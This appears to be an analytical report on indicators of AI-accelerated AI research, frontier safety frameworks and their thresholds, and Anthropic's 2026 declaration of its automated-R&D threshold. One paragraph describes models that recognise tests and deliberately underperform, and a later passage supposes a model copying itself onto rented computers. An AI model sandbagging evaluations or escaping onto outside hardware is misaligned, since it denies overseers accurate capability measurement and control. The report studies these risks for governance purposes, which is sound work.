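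Even a large gain for each researcher may have a small effect on AI progress as a whole. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training, so for AI to double the overall pace through methods alone, they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the effect of researchers' work grows only with its square root, so making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times because ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

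By the same arithmetic, if researchers worked twice as fast, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.2 would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to 109, which is still inside METR's 95% range of 107 to 161 days. AI could therefore double every researcher's speed without clearly changing the time horizon trend.

A company can't conclude much about AI's contribution to progress from a steady rise in its capability index alone. AI might be contributing little, or it might be making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, in which case progress would have slowed without it.

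To help separate these explanations, companies could also record how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing instead of salaries, and how much AI-written work a person checks before anyone uses it. If researchers stopped writing code and spent their days choosing between experiments that AI had designed, the change would appear in their timesheets before it appeared in any capability index. Checking rates would also show whether human oversight was keeping up.

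Outsiders rarely see such figures. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The main measures belong at different points in the chain:

| Measure | Link | Main weakness as an early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of code that AI writes | Driver | Can rise a great deal without faster progress |
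| Speed-up of researchers | Driver | Few people will still work without AI for comparison |
| Time horizon | State | Loses precision when long tasks run out |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | State | Has no unit in which to set a danger threshold |
| Tests on an organisation's own work | Close to impact | May change only when useful automation has already arrived |

### What the indicators miss

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, but public indicators mostly cover released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the acceleration was clear when unreleased models were included. If a company withholds a model for four months and capability doubles in that time, the public figure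 is half the true one. Testing adds at least another week or two to the delay, and METR doesn't test every model.

Benchmark scores can also overstate how much useful work a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence on a separate test that it cannot. These tests are useful checks on the benchmarks, but a pass mark gives poor early warning because a model can improve for a year without passing and then pass with the next release. Planners therefore need to see how far below the mark each model fell.

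Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with the time horizons that other people had projected from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the projections, since METR had not measured those horizons directly.

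The benchmarks are still useful despite a gap of this size. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of about 22 months. If that delay stays constant, benchmarks would be a good leading indicator of what AI can do in real work, with nearly two years of extra notice. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. In that case, the extra notice would keep growing, and some alarms would turn out to be false. Five months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether the gap is widening.

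Models that recognise tests could cause the opposite error. Recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. A model that held back in tests would appear less capable than it is and might never trigger a warning. Harder tests wouldn't help, because the model could hold back on those too. Testers can compare its test results with records of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to think anyone is measuring it, but AI companies hold most of those records.

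## Capability thresholds and the responses attached to them

An indicator of AI progress, such as a model's time horizon, becomes a trigger for action only when someone has decided which ability would be dangerous and what to do once a model has it. Many AI developers have written such decisions into *frontier safety frameworks*, policies for their most capable ("frontier") models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, lists twelve developers that have published one.

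### How a framework works as a warning system

A framework starts from *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless its developer strengthened the safeguards. The developer tests its models for signs that they are approaching a threshold. Because models keep improving between tests, the tests should give a warning some way below it. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer must secure it against theft and guard against misuse or misbehaviour when people run it.

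Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest description of the margin between a warning and a critical level. The company tests each new frontier model before its first release to outsiders. For each critical level, it also sets an "alert threshold" meant to show that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

The faster progress is, the lower the alert threshold has to be. Suppose a dangerous ability corresponded to a time horizon of 160 hours, horizons doubled every 131 days, and full assessments were six months apart. The horizon would grow 2.6-fold between assessments, so the alert threshold could be no higher than about 61 hours. If safeguards then took three months to prepare, the limit would fall to about 38 hours, or 19 hours if horizons doubled every 89 days. Google DeepMind describes its margin in words rather than numbers, and says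 it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress makes the "safety buffer" too small.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two main capability levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's equivalent is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose third version came out in February 2026.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
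| Threshold | Critical levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks | High and Critical levels for each risk | Separate thresholds for weapons and for AI research |
| Tests | Before a new frontier model's first outside release | Results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group | Results go into regular risk reports |
| Margin | An alert threshold for each critical level | In practice, OpenAI has acted when it couldn't rule a level out | Reports every three to six months; it too has acted when it couldn't rule a threshold out |
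| Response | A plan drawn up after the alert, usually with stronger security and use safeguards | High: safeguards before release. Critical: during development as well | Stronger safeguards, but no longer a promise to pause alone |

The three also differ on when they require safeguards. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires safeguards on use only when it releases a model to outsiders. For risks from AI that does AI research, it also requires them for high-risk internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Safeguards during development matter most for a model that can break into computers, because it could do damage while its developer is still testing it.

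Each framework allows a weaker response. If a Google DeepMind model sets off an alert but experts judge it far from the critical level, the company may respond by updating the alert threshold. That is right if the test was badly designed, but it would also be an easy way to dismiss a correct alert. Outsiders can tell which has happened only if the company publishes its reasons.

A developer may also take its competitors into account. Google DeepMind reasons that if similar models are already public with few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk. OpenAI has a comparable clause, as did the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025. This reasoning can be correct for each release while the total risk keeps growing, because the small additions accumulate.

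### Few thresholds have numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, grades the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could make up much of their shortfall by adopting practices that competitors already use.

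Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on putting numbers to capability thresholds. A typical threshold is "meaningful uplift", or significant help to someone who wants to do harm, with no measure of how much help counts. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is an exception. It is met when a full model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

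Developers gave even fewer numbers for safeguards. None scored above 10% for measurable targets, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Seven of the twelve also scored 10% or less on how often they test. Without knowing the interval between tests, an outsider can't tell whether the margin is wide enough.

Numerical thresholds can also make it easier to see when a company weakens its framework. A draft of the framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contained specific thresholds. The company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out.

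Thresholds described in words can still work if they are specific enough, as OpenAI's cyber threshold later showed. But a precise threshold can be set at the wrong level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, objects that the High level for cyberattacks requires a model to automate the work, although AI might help human attackers enormously before then.

The grades are based on companies' documents, not their conduct, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had a fixed schedule for testing and a stronger commitment to pause than the current version.

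### Acting before confirmation

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although it had not established that the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only basic technical training. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4. In one small trial, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic added filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, tightened its security against theft, and called the step provisional.

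Acting whenever one can't rule out danger means setting a very low alarm level. By the cost-loss rule, that makes sense only for responses that cost little compared with the harm. For example, safeguards that cost $50 million a year and would prevent an attack that did $50 billion worth of damage would be worth having if the yearly chance of such an attack was above 0.1%. Filters of this kind use computing power and sometimes refuse legitimate biologists, but a company can loosen or remove them later.

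A randomised trial has since tested whether AI of that period helped novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. Their tasks resembled steps in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

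This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, and that written tests had made the danger look greater than it was. Even with an impressive written plan, a novice still has to do the lab work, such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

The trial is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about one time in four. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a large one. The trial also did not test trained biologists or newer models.

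The result also came nine months after Anthropic had to decide. If time horizons doubled every 131 days, they grew about fourfold in that time, so developers had already replaced the models the trial tested. The result makes the May 2025 alarm seem more likely to have been false. But whether the decision was a mistake depends on what Anthropic knew then and how burdensome the safeguards were, and the trial measured neither.

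Another alarm of this kind turned out to be correct. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The evidence was a few days old. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

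On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold, and the company released it two days later with stronger protections. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, people would have kept using the model under the old rules for another 25 days.

It is unusual to know how much such a precaution slows development or how much computing power it uses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. The alarm about Astra does not account for all of this, because OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even so, the figures suggest that a false alarm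 would have delayed OpenAI's work by weeks and used a noticeable amount of computing power.

The Astra alarm gave almost no lead time, since the model may already have been over the threshold when the alarm was raised. OpenAI could respond within days only because it could stop the work. Many of its research jobs were still paused eleven days later, pending safer computing environments.

OpenAI has since proposed moving the check earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, says developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Developers would need evidence that continuing is safe, rather than being free to continue until evidence of danger appears.

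### Five answers to the evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice with less information. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

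One answer is to extend the developers' approach to governments. Under an *if-then commitment*, a government or company agrees now on what it will do if a model shows a particular ability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, explain that this doesn't require anyone to predict when the ability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can sign the same agreement as someone who expects it in 2050, and those who prove too pessimistic lose little by signing.

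Mengesha and colleagues also describe how triggers can fail. Parties can disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it. Developers set different thresholds, outsiders have no reliable way to check them, and commercial pressure tends to overcome voluntary restraint. These problems are as much a reason for outside testing and enforcement as a reason against triggers.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of triggers. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they recommend that indicators prompt officials to reassess their plans rather than set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to challenge it for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their meaning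 when models reach them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

The history is weaker evidence against triggers than it seems. Nobody had attached a response to those examinations, so the lack of one shows only that milestones do little without a planned response. The Somali famine warnings also prompted meetings, but most agencies still waited for the second rainy season to fail before responding.

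Sarma and colleagues want specific signs that would prompt reassessment, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks, or that automates more than half of AI research. They also accept that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would be far worse than building the means to test models too early. But they warn that people can use this asymmetry to justify almost any precaution, while the harm from a bad rule is easy to overlook because nobody can count the research it discouraged.

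A third proposal borrows from banking. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, objects that present frameworks look at one model at a time, while risk can build up across the whole industry. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. Mehta would therefore have safeguards tighten by degrees as AI advances, as banks' capital buffers do when credit grows. The scheme would begin with models that companies use internally, and its main risk measure is

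risk score = C × A × R

where C is the computing power used in training, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many people and systems it can reach. Both A and R run from 0 to 1. A higher score would mean tighter limits on the model's access to tools and networks, slower deployment and more frequent audits. When the industry's total score rose quickly, requirements would tighten for everyone. A failed test for a dangerous ability could also tighten them at once.

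Another of Mehta's measures counts the hours experts have spent trying to break a model, and gives more weight to independent testers with full access. In his illustrative weights, an hour of testing with full access counts for 1, and an hour when the tester can only send questions and read the answers counts for 0.2.

The scheme would have the usual advantages of a sliding scale over a single trigger. But A and R measure a model against the most independent and most widely used models in the industry. If every company's models became twice as independent, A would stay the same, and only C could reflect the danger. Mehta sees this moving standard as an advantage, but the credit-to-GDP gap has the same weakness when a long boom raises its trend. Bank supervisors could check their formula against dozens of past crises, but there is no comparable record for AI.

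Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments prepare to respond whatever the forecast. For example, officials can work out today who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down. Planning for the most likely danger can fail even when the general prediction is right. A flu pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms.

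In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against scenarios that included cyberattacks and loss of control of an AI system. Most would not be usable in time without preparation. Coordinating government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every way of setting priorities, so a government could start on those before deciding how much risk to accept. No capability received more than two ratings, and the team is not highly confident in the results.

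In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy should favour resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, over early restrictions on AI models. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because organisations and laws change slowly. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information showing whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they think it is better to put the defence in email filters than in the model. Restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies, making society more dependent on those companies' safeguards.

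The novice trial supports their point that a capable model doesn't remove the practical obstacles to doing harm. The Astra case is harder for them to answer, because slow adoption doesn't protect against a model that can break into computers during testing. They could reply that defenders can use such a model too, which is also why OpenAI wanted to release it.

The five positions differ largely because they start from different assumptions:

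| Position | Assumed lead time | Assumed cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Long enough to test for the ability and have safeguards ready | Moderate, since the response applies only after a threshold |
| Reassessment | Long enough for officials to deliberate after the signal | High for a wrong automatic response, low for a review |
| Graded buffers | Weeks to a few quarters | Low, since a small error changes the requirements only slightly |
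| Response capacity | Possibly none | Low, since the same capacity is useful in many crises |
| Resilience | Years or decades for most effects | High for restrictions, low for better defences |

More than one of these assumptions can be right, because lead time depends on the harm. If AI displaces workers over several years, governments can watch employment and wages before they decide how much help to give. Sarma and colleagues add that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes would take years to build, so governments would need to start building them before the job losses. With Astra, OpenAI had a few days. A government that needed three months to reassess its policy would have finished two months after the model's release.

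## One AI threshold from definition to response

Anthropic spent much of 2026 judging whether it had met a threshold for the speed of its own progress, whereas OpenAI's cyber threshold concerned what a single model could do. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July, the company meets the threshold when one year brings as much progress as two years did at the earlier pace, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Cotra explains that the earlier pace is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

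The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes the doubled pace or expects it, so the company can give a warning before the doubling appears in its data. It also needs little proof of the cause, since AI's role only has to be plausible.

METR calls the threshold an early warning. A doubled pace is not a disaster in itself, but the worry is that as better AI speeds up research, models will improve faster than people can check them. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic treats a doubling as the point where this kind of self-improvement may start to be a problem.

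### From "very low" risk to a declared threshold

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | METR publishes its review of Anthropic's February risk report |
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models that METR later reviews |
| Mid-August | Anthropic reports that acceleration is still below 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it may soon meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes an estimate of 1.9 |
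| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model |

In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR asked for other evidence that would be better leading indicators.

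That review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already built. Anthropic's case therefore no longer covered the company's strongest model by the time outsiders had checked the case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, came with a revised threshold for automated research. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but with less confidence than before. It was less confident still in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

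METR read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that the acceleration was 1.97. "About 2" would have been more informative to the public than "less than 2". METR's researchers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. They found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by 15 July, although most leaned towards thinking it had not.

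Meanwhile, Anthropic was using a stronger model, "Model 2", internally and did not plan to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

Anthropic made its next statements in documents for investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model, while the investor document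 is about where the research is heading.

### How the slope is estimated

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to notes on one of the company's system cards, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic pools about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with Epoch AI's public data. Few results overlap, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

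The analyst plots each model's score against its date and fits one straight line before a chosen break and another after it. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives slopes of 15.5 and 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. METR put the break at October 2025 and included models Anthropic had not released, dating each from the day most employees could use it. Its ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

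The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, mainly about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit, so nothing fixes how large a point near the top of the scale is compared with one lower down. An assumption that stretched the upper part of the scale by 20% would raise a ratio of 1.9 to 2.3, and one that compressed it by 20% would lower the ratio to 1.5.

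The baseline is just as important. METR's ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly for part of that time. Since the threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, a slow baseline makes the threshold look closer than it is. If the proper baseline were 18 points a year instead of 15.5, the recent pace of 28.8 would be only 1.6 times as fast. When METR included every developer's models, its estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4 times.

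A change in the trend also takes time to show up in the slope. Suppose scores scatter by 2 points around the trend and a new model arrives every two months. After three models, the standard error of the new slope is about 8.5 points a year, too large to confirm a rise of 13.3. After a fourth, it is 5.4, and the rise is about 2.5 standard errors. So even an analyst who knew the old slope exactly and when it had changed would need models spanning about half a year to confirm the rise. Each score also reflects research finished some time before the model was ready.

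The estimates rose as Anthropic added models. Mowshowitz notes that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the system card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. The rise may be partly real acceleration and partly the same change becoming easier to see.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI probably accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the added 0.9, which would easily meet the requirement that AI account for a substantial part of the increase.

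The 80% is a subjective judgement, though, and METR attached substantial uncertainty to it. Some of the evidence came from interviews, in which one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR had used to choose between explanations.

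Employees' estimates are weaker evidence still. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra calculated that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast to double overall progress, and she finds the closeness of the two figures surprising. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic had published a fourfold figure in the spring, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* conceded that the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

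The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), pointing out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic was only getting the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. The fall to 1.4 when METR included all developers fits this explanation, because the pooled baseline would already include OpenAI's faster progress.

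This is a serious objection, and the published index isn't enough to settle it. METR's newest data points make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but better training methods could also have caused a lasting change. METR's answer depends mostly on what it saw inside the company.

Others suspect that part of the rise was a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model and that later models might return to a slower pace. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. METR's finding about training compute counts against the first suggestion but not the second.

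These explanations imply different things about the models still to come:

| Explanation | Slope of the index over the next models |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research more as it improves | Rises above 29 points a year |
| Reasoning training arrived late at Anthropic | Stays near 29 |
| A larger class of model caused a jump | Falls back towards 15.5 |

By the same rough calculation, telling these apart would take about half a year of new models, until the middle of 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by then. Waiting for the index to confirm the cause may therefore mean waiting until the feared situation has arrived.

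### Whether the alarm came early or late

Anthropic declared the threshold met although its newest model had not met it and METR's central estimate of the pace was slightly below 2. On this evidence, the company raised the alarm before it was certain. If METR's interval is read as a spread of probabilities, the chance that the pace exceeded 2 was very roughly 40%, before allowing for other ways to analyse the data. That probability is far too low for scientific confirmation, but it is high enough to justify any response whose downsides are less than 40% of the loss it would avoid.

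The warning looks late. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to say so. At twice its old pace, the company would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about eight months. METR's outside check took almost as long. Its researchers had access to the data from 12 August to 29 October and published a week later. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

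The clause about expectations makes the delay harder to defend. In August Anthropic had an estimate just under 2, a stronger model in internal use and no plan for a broad slowdown. It could have declared the threshold met then based on its expectations, as it did in November. But it thought the August estimate was probably too high, and most of METR's reviewers also leaned against a crossing by July, so it would be unfair to call the August judgement plainly wrong. Still, the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", made the position sound safer than the private report did.

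A single alarm level at 2 made this worse. The danger does not jump when the ratio goes from 1.9 to 2.1, and METR's data could not distinguish the two. A response that grew in steps, starting at 1.5, would have begun by September at the latest, and it would have mattered much less whether the right number was 1.97 or 2.03.

The lead time that remained in November depends on what happens after the doubling. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, every dangerous ability arrives in half the time planners had expected. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and bottlenecks could slow the acceleration. METR found no clear bottlenecks, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted its analysis of them. Planners who need 18 months to prepare a response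 therefore can't tell from the public evidence whether they are on time or already six months late.

Forecasters have also been surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. These misses are a reason not to assume the next stage will be slow, though they don't show the 1.9 figure is right.

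### What outsiders cannot check

The index has a more basic weakness than noise because Anthropic trains the models, builds most of the benchmarks, calculates the scores and chooses what to publish. The company has reasons both to overstate its progress, since fast progress appeals to investors, and to understate it, since a crossed threshold invites restrictions. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that using AI to improve AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

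METR's involvement reduces this problem. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it had the right to disclose where redactions affected them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to test the unreleased models itself.

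Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, admitted that the redactions would make the work harder for outsiders to verify, but said the details had commercial value and could help rivals speed up their own research. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that nobody could say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

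The reason is plausible. If the evidence included methods that double the pace of research, publishing them would spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn about. The same reason would also suit a company that wanted to protect its lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so reading it might not end the dispute.

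Mowshowitz thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the assessment at all, but he wants Congress to see the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena it. A subpoena would address the commercial objection fairly well, since officials can read confidential evidence without publishing it. It would also give the evidence to people with the power to act on it, whereas METR can only advise.

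### The six-week delay

Anthropic had a threshold well before it had decided how to respond. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, says that in its filing of 2 November the company had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, and was still considering how to write human control into its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of the policy after the threshold was met.

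On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

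The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) models the effect of the six-week training delay. Its median estimate is that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. One likely reason the postponement is shorter than the delay is that researchers can keep improving their methods while the large run waits, then use the better methods when it starts.

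Two or three days is the right figure for anyone who hoped the delay would give governments or other companies more time. It is less suitable for judging Amodei's stated aim, because six weeks of work on security could prevent a theft or catch a fault in the next model even if that model's abilities arrive almost on schedule. Whether that work succeeds will depend on what Anthropic completes by January, so the company could make the delay easier to judge by publishing what must be ready before training starts.

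Critics mainly object that one company cannot slow the field by itself. When AI companies temporarily changed pace around the start of September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The November delay has the same weakness, because Anthropic chose its length and can end it, and its competitors made no matching promise. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, and its chair Max Tegmark had gone further earlier that month and condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

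Anthropic had held that pacing should cover the whole industry. Mowshowitz read its October filing as a sign that it would not slow down alone, so the delay was more than he had expected. In August, he had also predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company whose model crossed a threshold without obvious harm would rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did neither in November. But its policy no longer included a promise to pause alone, so it decided the length of the delay after the alarm, when a long one would cost the most.

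The delay will also make the next reading harder to interpret. At 29 points a year, the index rises about 3.3 points in six weeks. If the next model arrives six weeks late and is no more capable than it would have been on time, it will score that far below the trend, and an analyst who forgets the delay could take the shortfall as evidence that the acceleration was never real.
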